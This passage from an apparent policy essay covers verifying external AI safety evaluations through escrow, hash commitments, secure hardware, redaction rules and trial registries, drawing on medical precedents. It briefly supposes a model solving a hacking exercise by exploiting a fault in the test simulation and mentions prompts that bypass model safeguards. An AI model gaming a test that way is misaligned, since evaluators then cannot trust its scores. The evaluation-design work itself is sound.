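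Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the violations and the researchers say it never explained them. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but less than six weeks later it announced a new agreement with METR.

The fear of a chilling effect is harder to dismiss, and it does not depend on OpenAI's motives. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over contacts with METR, but doesn't know what the colleague did, may tell evaluators as little as possible. The list of approved employees might help if it clearly permits those on it to speak. It would help more if OpenAI also published rules on what staff may tell evaluators. The company could then name the rule an employee had broken, and employees could show that they had followed the rules.

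## Placing results in escrow

An evaluator with the right to publish may choose not to, or may agree with the developer not to. Escrow makes both harder because a third party already holds the material when the result comes in. In the closest scientific precedent, the device maker Medtronic gave Yale University its trial data on a disputed product in 2011, and two unfavourable reviews appeared in 2013. For AI, researchers have built prototypes that use a computer chip or a mathematical proof to verify a score, but the language models they tested were small.

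Ayres and Unkovic (2012) point out in *Information Escrows* that depositors have to trust the holder, but that the holder has almost nothing to decide in most real escrows.

### The plan, the logs and the result

The evaluator in the hacking test can deposit three things, each at a different time. The table follows the schedule in the registered plan and the model contract.

| Step | Plan | Logs | Finished result |
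|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | On 1 June the evaluator deposits the full plan, including the secret exercises. | The testing software sends each log when the attempt ends, before anyone has seen a score. | Thirty days after the last run, the evaluator deposits its draft and all scores, then shows them to the developer. |
| Proof of date | The holder publishes a dated receipt with a hash of the text. | The holder publishes the number of logs and a hash of them every evening. | The holder publishes a dated receipt with a hash of the draft. |
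| Release condition | The evaluator retires the exercises, or two years pass. | Sixty days pass after the last run. | Sixty days pass after the last run and the evaluator has not published. |
| Release | Everyone can read the exercises. | Qualified researchers can study the logs for at least five years. | Everyone gets the scores and the draft. |
| Objection | An arbitrator checks whether an exercise is too dangerous to publish. | The arbitrator rules on individual logs within seven days. The others go out on time. | The scores go out anyway. Only a disputed passage waits for the arbitrator. |

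The logs are the most useful deposit because other people can rescore them. The draft is mainly a fallback, and the holder can leave it sealed if the evaluator publishes the same scores on time.

The holder should release everything unless the arbitrator tells it not to. If it had to wait for permission, a developer could block a release by objecting and then not responding.

### Sealing a plan with a hash

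A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code or to recover the text from the code.

Suppose the evaluator wants to commit to part of its plan on 1 June but keep it secret until 31 August. It writes "Main score: mean of three runs. Threshold: 60" and adds a long random string. It runs the whole text through the hash function and publishes the resulting hash, say 9f3a...c21e, on a site that records the date. On 31 August it publishes the text and the random string. Anyone can then calculate the hash and compare it with the one from June. If the evaluator had changed the 60 to a 70, the hashes would not match.

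The random string prevents a developer from guessing the threshold. Without it, a developer that knew the standard wording could compute the code for every whole-number threshold from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits multiplies those 101 possibilities by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

This method, a cryptographic commitment, proves that the text has not changed since June. It doesn't force anyone to reveal the text, and it doesn't show how many other sealed plans exist. A developer could seal one plan with a threshold of 60 and another with a threshold of 70, get a result of 63, and reveal only the second plan.

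Escrow can deal with both problems if the holder receives the text and the random string on the day the hash appears. The holder then reveals every plan on the agreed date, so nobody can claim to have lost the string. The holder should also number the plans publicly. A developer could still publish another hash elsewhere, so readers should give no weight to plans that are not on the numbered list.

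### Release conditions that never come true

Ayres and Unkovic describe several kinds of escrow, two of which suit AI evaluations. In one, a depositor leaves papers to an archive that will open them after a certain number of years, as presidents and judges sometimes do. The depositor wants the papers released but may die or decide against it first. A developer that promises to publish its hacking score is in a similar position, but it may change its mind within days.

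In the other kind, the depositor hopes the holder never releases the deposit. An addiction clinic in Denver had patients write letters incriminating themselves, which it would send if they tested positive for cocaine. A doctor's letter might go to the state medical board. An AI developer could agree that a regulator will receive all its logs if the evaluator's report is late. The developer would then have a strong reason to let the evaluator finish on time.

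Some deposits are never released because the release condition is never met. Ayres and Unkovic propose an escrow for complaints of sexual harassment, which would go to the authorities only after a second person had accused the same harasser. In their simulation, nearly 75% of the deposited complaints were never matched. When release required three complaints, the figure rose to 97%. For AI evaluations, a condition such as "30 days after the model's public release" might also never be met, since the developer may use the model only internally. Every deposit therefore needs a fixed date by which it will be released even if the condition hasn't been met.

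An escrow for complaints might also help evaluators that fear losing access. An evaluator that felt pressure to soften a report could deposit a complaint, which the holder would publish once a second evaluator complained about the same developer. But the simulations suggest that such an escrow helps mainly where few people complain openly. Where most people do, it slightly reduces the number of investigations, because some people deposit complaints they would otherwise have made openly. Each developer also has only a few evaluators, so many complaints would stay unmatched.

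### Medtronic's data at Yale

Medtronic sold Infuse, a protein that makes bone grow, for operations that join two vertebrae. The usual alternative was bone from the patient's own hip. In June 2011 a medical journal devoted an issue to criticism of the published evidence. *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery* (Aspenberg, 2011) points out that researchers reported no complications from the protein in 13 industry-sponsored trials with 780 patients, although regulators' databases and independent studies showed several kinds. Yale Alumni Magazine's *This just in*, describing a Senate investigation, reports that company employees also helped draft and edit studies whose listed authors received millions of dollars.

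According to the magazine, Medtronic turned to Yale to clear its name. The Star Tribune reported that the company's new chief executive also pushed for the agreement. In slides presented with Medtronic in 2012, Yale argued to companies that a fair review of all the data was better than speculation based on some of it.

In August 2011, Medtronic (2011) announced a grant to Yale of about $2.5 million, or roughly $150,000 for each trial the reviewers eventually received. The company promised to hand over all its patient data, published or not, and to take no part in choosing the reviewers, conducting the reviews or deciding how Yale released the data.

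Low, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, give the fullest account of what followed, though several of them had worked on the project. Yale chose teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, and in December 2011 it sent both the data on 2,091 patients in 17 trials. Neither team knew what the other was doing, and both had to send questions for Medtronic through Yale. Kuntz, who was Medtronic's chief scientific officer, says in *Yale-Medtronic Experience* that the company's staff could explain the data but not discuss the review methods, and that they logged every question and answer.

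The separation was incomplete, because a Medtronic representative helped review the drafts despite the company's promise to stay out of the reviews. The teams also did not register their plans publicly until February 2012, more than two months after they received the data. The public versions left out the details of the analysis, although the teams had deposited fuller plans with Yale.

The York team found that Infuse helped the bones join but reduced pain by too little to matter to patients. The Oregon team found no proven advantage over a bone graft and wrote that it was "difficult to identify clear indications" for the product. The Oregon team also found that the risk of cancer after two years was 3.45 times as high with Infuse, although the cases were few and of different types. After four years, both teams estimated nearly double the risk, but the margins of error were wide enough to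 include no increase.

The teams differed partly because York combined all types of operation while Oregon analysed them separately. Both choices were defensible. If Medtronic had deposited only a finished report, readers would have seen one interpretation and might not have realised there was another. Two teams could also differ on the hacking test if one counts an exercise as solved when the model finds the file through a fault in the simulation and the other doesn't.

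The deposit also let outsiders measure selective reporting. *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data* (Rodgers, Brown and colleagues) compared the patient data with the company's internal reports and the published articles. The University of York said this work confirmed that the literature had only partially reported harms.

Medtronic wrote in *First-of-Its-Kind Independent Review of INFUSE® Bone Graft Coordinated by Yale University* (2013) that the findings added to the evidence for Infuse as "a safe and effective treatment option" for approved uses. It did not mention that the Oregon team had struggled to find a clear use for the product. An escrow can't prevent a company from describing results favorably, but here readers could check Medtronic's statement against the reviews.

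The case has an important weakness as a model for AI, because Medtronic agreed to the deposit after its trials had finished, when it already had the data and staying silent was hurting it. An AI developer would have to agree before the test, when nobody yet suspects it of anything. The case does show that a company can hand over its data, pay for the review and still not get the answer it wanted.

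Yale also could not easily check that the deposit was complete. The Star Tribune had reported that Medtronic would provide data from 44 studies, but the teams received 17 trials. The larger number may include studies of other uses, such as broken legs, but a holder needs an independent list of tests to be sure. Medtronic also gave the patients new random numbers and kept the only key, which protected the patients' privacy but made it harder for Yale to trace a record back to a hospital.

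Critics could object that Medtronic had paid Yale. Harlan Krumholz, who led the project, answered in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Sunshine in medical research* that anyone who distrusted the findings could check the data. But *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) reports that the partnership and the data sharing ended in 2015, so new researchers had about two years to check the data. When their agreements expired, researchers who had received the data also had to certify that they had destroyed their copies. An escrow agreement for AI should state how long the logs will stay available, and the developer should not be able to shorten that period.

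### Signed results from secure hardware

Software that sends logs to a holder can't be trusted if the developer controls the machine it runs on. Some processors offer a partial solution by running a program in an enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read or alter.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran evaluations inside enclaves. The developer loads its encrypted model, and the evaluator loads its encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. After the test, the hardware signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the system posts it to a public log. The statement proves that this test produced this result on this model, and users can later check that they are using the same model.

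The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. (Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The prototype also produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor.

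The four runs of the hacking test could use up to 4 billion tokens. At the prototype's rates, even this small model would cost about $230,000 and take 69 years of machine time, though many machines could share the work. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics processors with similar security features could cut the extra cost to about five times the normal price. But they noted in 2025 that these features did not work across several processors at once, which a frontier model would require. They tested only questions, summaries and chat prompts. A hacking test would also need its simulated networks inside the enclave.

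Anyone who relies on the signature has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Evaluators could repeat the test on hardware from several companies and let readers choose which signature to believe. But the model would then be in several enclaves, and a single faulty one could leak it.

### Cryptographic proofs of a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't rely on a hardware company. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it keeps chosen inputs secret. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), then proves that a model with this hash gave the claimed answers. With an extra step, the developer can prove the overall score without revealing the answers.

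The proof shows that a model with this score exists, but the developer might release a different one. South and colleagues therefore let users challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash. Such challenges don't help with a model that only the developer's staff can use.

Producing a proof takes much more computing than running the model. South and colleagues reduce the delay by giving the answer first and the proof later. But a language model needs a separate proof for every token, so the full hacking test could require 4 billion proofs. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a language model using nanoGPT, a small program designed to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

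The evaluator could instead demand proofs for a random sample, but a developer that wants to turn a 63 into a 59 has to fake only four of the 100 exercises. If the evaluator checks 20, it has a 60% chance of catching at least one fake. It would have to check 52 for a 95% chance.

Neither technology shows whether the developer ran the test privately beforehand, or how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's abilities. For now, depositing ordinary logs with a trusted organisation is more practical for frontier models, though it gives weaker proof that the logs are genuine.

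### Holders, courts and late releases

An escrow holder that hopes the developer will pay it again next year has a reason to accept a weak excuse for delay. Ayres and Unkovic recommend a firm legal separation between an escrow service and the institution that sponsors it, partly so that the institution can't press the service for early access to the deposits. For AI evaluations, the developer could pay the whole fee before the first run, or a shared industry fund could pay it.

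The evaluator can also encrypt the deposit and divide the key among three organisations so that any two can open it. If each organisation has an independent 10% chance of failing to act on the release date, the release fails only 2.8% of the time. A single careless or dishonest holder also can't leak the contents early. The three should not share a funder, or they may all fail for the same reason.

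The evaluator and the developer might also jointly ask for the deposit back. The agreement should require the holders to refuse, and it should give someone who wants the result, such as a government institute, the right to enforce it.

A court can order the holders to keep a deposit sealed, or to give it to someone who is suing the developer. Yale's agreements barred researchers from using the data in lawsuits, but a contract term like that doesn't bind a judge. The holders should announce any order if the court lets them, and release whatever the order doesn't cover. Because they have already published the hashes and the number of logs, the public will at least know that something is missing.

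Automatic release is dangerous when the logs contain a working attack. The evaluator should deposit the scores separately from anything hazardous, so that a dispute over the hazardous material can't delay the scores. The hardware prototype has a similar safeguard because its test code outputs only one overall result.

Finally, a result published on schedule can still come too late. Yale hoped to complete the Medtronic reviews within six months, but they appeared more than 22 months after the announcement. The drafts were ready about eight months after the data arrived, and peer review, revision and publication took another ten. A developer that releases a model every eight weeks would have released about 12 in that time. Even the 60-day limit for the hacking test is slightly longer than eight weeks. The testing software should therefore send the holders the bare scores along with the logs.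 If the developer releases the model before day 60, the holders should publish the scores on the day of release, and the full report can follow by day 60.

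## Deciding what may be withheld

An escrow holder that released every log of the hacking test on schedule might publish a working attack on real software. Any commitment to publish therefore needs an exception for dangerous or private material, and a developer with an unwelcome result will be tempted to stretch that exception. It is much harder to abuse if both sides write it before the test and apply the same wording to good and bad results.

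### Five grounds for secrecy

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities try to get a model to produce dangerous material, and sometimes they succeed. If they ask for help with a biological weapon and get a good answer, their logs contain part of a recipe. Nobody can withdraw it once it is published, so the answer, and often the question, may have to stay secret permanently. The share of questions the model answered well is far less useful to an attacker, but publishing it may still do some harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns of "attention hazards," in which a report can alert people to a way of misusing AI that they had not considered.

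Evaluators need to withhold a fixable weakness only until it is fixed. For example, they may find a prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards, or the model may find an unknown flaw in real software. The model's developer or the software's maker then needs time to fix the problem before attackers read about it. But if there is no deadline for publishing, a developer can keep a weakness secret by never fixing it.

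Personal data becomes a concern when evaluators read real conversations, for example to find out how often customers misuse a model. They can publish the totals immediately and leave out names and other identifying details permanently, because readers don't need them to judge the model. Personal data is rarely a concern in tests like the hacking exercises, where the networks are simulated.

Test questions have to stay secret from both the developer and the public until the evaluator retires them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this as a problem in which the evaluator and the developer each have something to hide from the other. In one attempt to solve it, the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The method used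 secure hardware, but readers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

Trade secrets, such as the details of computing power and training mentioned in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are the most troublesome ground for withholding information. Some are easy to reveal by accident. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Publishing raw data that looks harmless could therefore help a competitor.

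But facts that companies regard as trade secrets can also matter for judging a model's risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. METR faced this problem when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A trade secret can justify withholding how the developer achieved something, for as long as competitors could profit from knowing, but it doesn't justify withholding what the model can do. Competitors can't copy a model from a result such as 63, though the result may tell them how strong an unreleased model is. That advantage is short-lived, and a developer that wants outside evaluation has to accept some loss of this kind.

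### Tiers that can change with the result

The Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 kinds of information from biological evaluations into three tiers. The first is for the public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. The third is for those directly responsible for dealing with the risk, mainly the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies. The Forum notes that the tier for eight of the 18 may depend on the result.

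| Tier | Tier does not depend on the result | Tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, participants' background, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed analysis, outline of elicitation |
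| 3. Private | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

According to the footnotes, evaluators may also choose, after seeing the results, to withhold the exact branch of biology or describe the participants only vaguely.

Most of this is sensible. A full threat model explains how an attack would unfold, so it is safer to share it only with a small group. The Forum's experts disagreed about elicitation, and it offers a compromise in which evaluators could publish the hours they spent improving the model's performance without revealing the techniques. The ten days of work on prompts in the hacking plan are an example of what they could publish.

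The right-hand column of the first row is a problem because it makes disclosure depend on the result. On the hacking test, a developer whose model scored 40 could publish the model's name, a sample exercise, the method of analysis and the score, but if the model scored 63, the developer could withhold all four from the public. The Forum says that when a model crosses a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and share only something like an overall risk level. It also advises teams to "consider disclosing findings based on the outcome of the evaluation". A developer with a bad result could follow this advice and still hide nearly everything readers would want to know.

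The Forum gives a reason for the difference. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* an ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and there should be little dangerous material to expose. Both points are right, and they justify describing reassuring tests in detail, but they don't justify saying less about alarming tests, except where a particular passage would help an attacker.

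There is a better reason to withhold a model's name. The Forum doesn't want reports to point attackers to a model that is unusually good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards. But if the model is already public, attackers can find this out without the report, and the Forum accepts that naming the model gives outside security experts a chance to help. If the model is not yet public, the developer can fix the safeguards before releasing it. A rule of withholding the names of the most dangerous models would mainly protect developers that release them without fixing the safeguards.

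The Forum calls its tiers preliminary, and they reflect the thinking of its member companies, which would themselves use the exceptions. It doesn't say who should settle disagreements over whether a finding is too dangerous to publish.

### The Canadian alternative

In guidance published by ISED, Canada's industry department, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to be as open as possible by default. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from AISI, the institute's British counterpart, describes this guidance as a case for maximum transparency.

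The guidance also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to repair the model. The Canadian institute says that the reasons for secrecy usually concern the design of the evaluation, and it lists datasets with dangerous contents, techniques for getting round safeguards, and questions that developers might train on. An evaluator knows most of this before the first run, so it can decide what to withhold before it knows the score. It discovers some successful techniques for defeating safeguards only during the test, but it can still agree beforehand to withhold any that it finds.

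If a dataset is too dangerous to release, the institute also suggests that evaluators instead explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps provide artificial examples. It expects that evaluators will have to withhold a large proportion of the questions at risk of contamination, although they still disagree about how much.

The guidance also has a loophole, because it tells evaluators to withhold all features of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could assist malicious actors, and that phrase could be interpreted to cover a great deal. It doesn't address trade secrets, disputes or when secrecy should end.

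### A procedure for redaction

An agreement can fill these gaps with five rules.

1. **Fix the categories before testing.** The developer and the evaluator publish a closed list with the registered plan. Each entry should describe a kind of material, such as "commands that exploit an unrepaired flaw in real software", because an outsider can check a passage against that description. "Information that could assist attackers" is too vague. SecureBio judges biological hazards by a fixed list of material, called the BioTIER refusal set, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or by both.

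2. **Always publish the existence of the test and a headline finding.** The headline should name the model and give a number. A risk level of "high" could describe a model that solves 61 exercises or one that solves 98. The number needs a margin of error too. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% range of 74 to 89.

3. **Let someone other than the developer decide disputes.** The evaluator shouldn't have to fight every case alone. METR admits that in its *Frontier Risk Report* it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies. The arbitrator named in the contract can rule instead, with advice from a specialist who has no ties to either side. The arbitrator can also stop a careless evaluator from publishing something dangerous.

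4. **Describe what is missing and whether it matters.** The report marks every gap, gives the ground for it and explains its effect on the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample question with the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that four steps are missing, that they ran to about 600 words, and that the question was of average difficulty. *STREAM* also recommends giving omitted details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement about them.

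5. **Set a date for review.** For weaknesses in a model, the Forum suggests wider release after a repair or after a fixed period, such as 12 months. On the review date, the material should come out unless the arbitrator finds that the original reason still applies and sets a new date. Recipes for weapons need the opposite default, and should stay sealed unless the arbitrator clears them.

The fourth rule is easier to neglect for small gaps than for large ones. The unmarked omissions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* may each have been minor, but readers can't judge how much they add up to. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, METR tried to indicate every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. This helps readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

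### The same rule for a 40 and a 63

Suppose the plan registered on 1 June lists three categories of information that may be withheld: the exercises themselves, commands that exploit unrepaired flaws in real software, and details of the model's architecture. During the test, the model sometimes reaches the hidden file through a real flaw that nobody had reported. The table shows the report that the same rule produces for each result.

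| Part of the report | Score of 40 | Score of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, dates and number of runs | Published | Published |
| Headline | 40 of 100, range 31 to 50; the model falls short of the threshold | 63 of 100, range 53 to 72; the extra safeguards apply |
| Exercises | One published, chosen by lot before the first run; the rest secret until retired, or for two years | The same |
| Commands that exploit unrepaired flaws | Removed from the logs of 4 solved exercises | Removed from the logs of 9 solved exercises |
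| Model architecture | One paragraph removed | One paragraph removed |
| Effect on the conclusion | None: without the 4 exercises, the score would be 36 | Important: without the 9 exercises, the score would be 54 |
| Review | When the flaws are repaired, or after 12 months | The same |

The report with the 63 has more gaps, but this is not a sign of abuse, because the rule depends on what a passage contains and a model that breaks into more networks will usually leave more dangerous commands in its logs. Abuse would mean removing a kind of passage from one report that the other report would have kept. A developer that asks to remove the names of the tools after a 63 should therefore have to show that it would have made the same request after a 40. It can't show that here, because the tools are in the public plan. Publishing the plan early settles many such arguments, since there is no point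 in redacting a method that is already public.

The row on the conclusion shows why a general assurance that "redactions were minor" isn't enough. If the score is 63, readers can't check nine of the successes, and the model crosses the threshold only if at least six of those are genuine. A developer could ask for the commands to stay secret and then tell journalists that the score is unproven. To prevent this, an independent expert should examine all nine and confirm in the report that the break-ins were real. If the score is 40, the omitted commands hardly matter. Readers would be more concerned about the 60 failures, so those logs should be as complete as possible.

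The rule also has to let the evaluator ask the arbitrator for an emergency exception if the model produces something dangerous that fits no category. The report should state that the exception was added after the results were in, give the reason, and still include the score.

### When the headline is dangerous

Sometimes the main finding alone can help an attacker. The Forum gives the example of a general finding that confirms a specific new biological threat. In hacking, an evaluation might test whether a model can break into a particular program that most hospitals use. If the published answer is yes, attackers learn that the program has a flaw worth looking for, even if the report contains no technical details.

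An evaluator can avoid most cases where a result would be dangerous to publish by drafting both possible headlines before the test. If either would be dangerous, the evaluator can ask a broader question, such as how many of ten widely used programs the model can break into, and leave the programs unnamed. A score of three out of ten would help readers judge the model's ability but reveal very little about whether any one hospital's software is vulnerable. This probably works for most tests of general ability.

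Some questions are too narrow for that, and some topics are classified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that outside testing can be especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. In such cases, the public may only ever see a fraction of the evidence.

If the evaluator can't make the headline safe to publish, it should seal the answer whatever the result. If it publishes every "no" and seals only the "yes" answers, readers who know the rule can infer a "yes" from a sealed headline, while others may assume that nothing is wrong. Sealing both answers avoids these problems. It also discourages abuse, because a developer that expects good news would lose the chance to publish it, and so has a reason to agree to a broader question.

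The full result should then go within days to a government body with the expertise to understand it, whether or not the developer consents. The public should learn that the test took place, which model it covered, that the headline is sealed, who holds it and when the next review is due. The arbitrator or the government body, never the developer, should decide whether to seal the headline.

Governments already receive some confidential information about AI risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years and report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if an incident affects critical infrastructure. But an alarming test score is not an incident, so results withheld from publication need a separate reporting duty.

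Telling a government is much better than telling nobody, because officials can warn hospitals, press for repairs or, if they have the legal power, delay a release. But it is a poor substitute for telling the public. In the case of the antidepressant trials, the US drug regulator had the full results, but doctors who relied on the journals did not. Officials may also have their own reasons for silence, such as wanting to use the model's hacking ability themselves or having promised not to hold back the industry. Outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on a warning if they don't know what it was.

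Even rare use of the exception could hide the results that matter most. On the scale where a model that solves 63 of the 100 exercises scores 0.37, suppose that officials rightly seal one headline result in ten, that these average 0.2, and that the other scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If any developer could get a seal by asking, and readers couldn't tell which seals were justified, developers with scores below about 0.13 would ask. The developer whose model solves 63 exercises would still publish, but the public would no longer see the results of models that solve more than 87.

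A government body should therefore have to justify each seal to a court, a parliamentary committee with security clearance, or somebody else outside the department that promotes the AI industry. It could also consult another country's institute, perhaps through the ten-member international network to which the Canadian and British institutes belong. A government would find it harder to suppress a result for domestic reasons if a foreign institute had also read it. Sharing results makes leaks more likely, so the most dangerous findings may need to be limited to two institutes. Each year, the body should publish the number of headlines it has sealed, the general subject of each and the number it has since released.

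## Checking and enforcing the commitment

A public list of registered evaluations lets anyone check whether a developer has published what it promised. Medicine has had such lists for two decades. Outsiders have used them to find thousands of missing results and many altered measures, but journals and regulators have rarely acted on these findings.

### Matching each plan to a report

Whoever checks the commitment has to start from the registry, because a developer's published reports cover only the tests that the developer chose to publish.

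For each registered plan, the checker notes the model, the main measure and the publication deadline, leaving out any test whose results aren't due yet. The checker then looks for a report from the developer or the evaluator, records its date, and compares its main measure with the one in the plan. A changed measure counts as outcome switching unless the report declares the change.

Suppose developers have registered 20 tests that are now due, and 16 have a report. Twelve of those reports are reassuring, meaning that the model stayed below the danger threshold.

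| What the checker finds | Tests | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on time, with the planned score | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Report late, with the planned score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Report on time, but with a different main score and without the planned one | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No report | 4 | ? | ? |

Of the 16 published reports, 12 (75%) are reassuring. With the four missing results included, the true rate could be as low as 12 out of 20 (60%), if all four are alarming, or as high as 16 out of 20 (80%), if all four are reassuring. In general, if *a* of *n* registered tests are known to be reassuring and *m* are missing, the true rate lies between *a/n* and (*a* + *m*)/*n*.

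This range holds whatever the reason the reports are missing. The published 75% is correct only if three of the four missing results are reassuring, and a reader who suspects that developers hide bad news should expect a figure nearer 60%. If one of the missing reports is found and its result is alarming, the range narrows to between 60% and 75%.

The two reports that replaced the planned main score with a different one widen the range. Nobody outside knows what the planned scores were, so the checker should treat those two results as missing too. That leaves ten results known to be reassuring and six unknown, so the true rate could be anything from 50% to 80%.

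The checker should also give separate figures for the share of reports published on time and the share published at all, because a developer that publishes everything a year late would score zero on the first measure and 100% on the second. In this example, 13 of the 20 reports (65%) came out on time and 16 (80%) came out eventually.

None of this covers unregistered tests. If developers secretly ran five more, the range based on the first count would run from 48% to 84%, and the checker could not tell. The list also needs to stay visible beside the percentages, because one alarming result about the most capable model may matter more than the other 19.

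### What COMPare found in five medical journals

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this kind of matching for clinical trials and then tried to get the mistakes corrected. They examined all 67 trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

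For each trial, one researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the registry entry from before that point. The researcher then listed the planned outcomes and searched the article and its appendices for each one. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

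Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy that needed correction. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome. Authors also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new.

These numbers measure how often authors departed from their plans, not how often a departure misled anyone. The 87% includes trials whose only fault was a missing secondary outcome, which may be trivial. The sample also came from six weeks at five prestigious journals, but the problem wasn't confined to that period. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared articles from high-impact journals in 2016 and 2017 with the results that the same trials had posted on the US registry.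 The two accounts differed on at least one result in 74% of the large late-stage trials it examined.

Goldacre and his team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, stating only the discrepancies and the guideline. The journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
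| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals* | 5 | 5 | 5, online at first |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |

*The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to send a letter about an article, but took an average of 150 days to publish such letters. Only one trial, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

The editors gave several reasons for their refusals. *NEJM* denied that it had ever required authors to follow CONSORT, and told the team that any interested reader could compare an article with its plan. *NEJM* and *JAMA* cited a lack of space, although the articles had included hundreds of unplanned outcomes. *JAMA* regarded errors in a registry as mainly a problem for the people who run it.

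*Annals* made the most serious objection, that plans can be wrong and researchers should be free to improve them. This is true, but CONSORT already allows improvements that authors declare. The journal also preferred protocols to registry entries, which it considered vague and out of date, but none of its five trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial. *Annals* later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had planned before COMPare complained.

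Goldacre and his team were involved in this dispute, so their account of the editors' behaviour is not neutral. But they put every coding sheet online, where hostile editors and authors could look for mistakes. They know of two errors among 756 discrepancies. They had hoped to continue after the first six weeks, but stopped because of the workload and the rejected letters.

The workload would be manageable for AI evaluations. If developers released 25 frontier models a year and each had five registered tests, one person working at COMPare's pace would need between 125 and 875 hours a year to check them all. Compulsory fields would reduce that time, since a program could compare the planned threshold of 60 with the one in the report.

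Corrections are harder to get. An AI developer has even less reason than a journal editor to print a complaint, because the editor didn't run the trial, while the developer is usually publishing its own results. The registry should therefore show the checker's findings and the developer's reply beside the plan, and neither side should need the other's permission to post.

### A law with large fines that nobody has paid

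Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Lawyers disagreed over which trials the law covered until a clearer rule took effect in January 2017. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late.

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), and had posted results, whether on time or late, for 2,686 (63.8%). The on-time rate stopped improving in mid-2018.

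Companies were far more likely than universities to meet the deadline, and sponsors with many registered trials did much better than those with few. This suggests that many breaches came from disorganisation rather than a wish to hide bad results. The US government's own trials had the worst on-time rate, at 31.4%. However, a company's overdue trial was more likely than a non-industry one to stay unreported, which disorganisation explains less well.

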